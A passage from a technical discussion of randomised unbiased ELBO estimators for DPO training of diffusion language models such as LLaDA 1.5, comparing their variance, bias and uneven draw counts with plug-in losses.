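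Unlike SUMO, this estimator can have both a finite variance and a finite average number of draws. Since the curvature of *f* is at most ¼, the correction is at most (*a* − *b*)²/32 in absolute value. Its mean square falls by a factor of about 4 per level, while the number of draws doubles. If *p*<sub>k</sub> falls by a factor of 2.8 per level, the variance and the average number of draws are both finite, and the average is 5.4 draws per ELBO, including the separate one. This requires the one-draw score to have a finite fourth moment, which it has in the *L*/*l* form if the network's log-probabilities are bounded.

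In the example, the unbiased estimate has a variance of about 0.29 for one pair, while the ordinary plug-in loss with five draws has a variance of 0.05 and a bias of 0.024. Averaged over a batch, the unbiased estimate has the smaller mean squared error only if the batch has more than about 400 pairs. LLaDA 1.5 used batches of 64, so the unbiased estimate would make each step less accurate, although its extra noise would average out over a long run and the plug-in loss's bias would not.

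The uneven workload is a practical obstacle. About one pair in 1,450 would need 256 draws or more, which is roughly 240 pairs in LLaDA 1.5's training set, and the rest of the batch would have to wait for them. The estimator would also still need shared draws, because the corrections would be enormous without them. None of the DPO methods described in earlier sections uses a randomised estimator of this kind, though others may have tried one.
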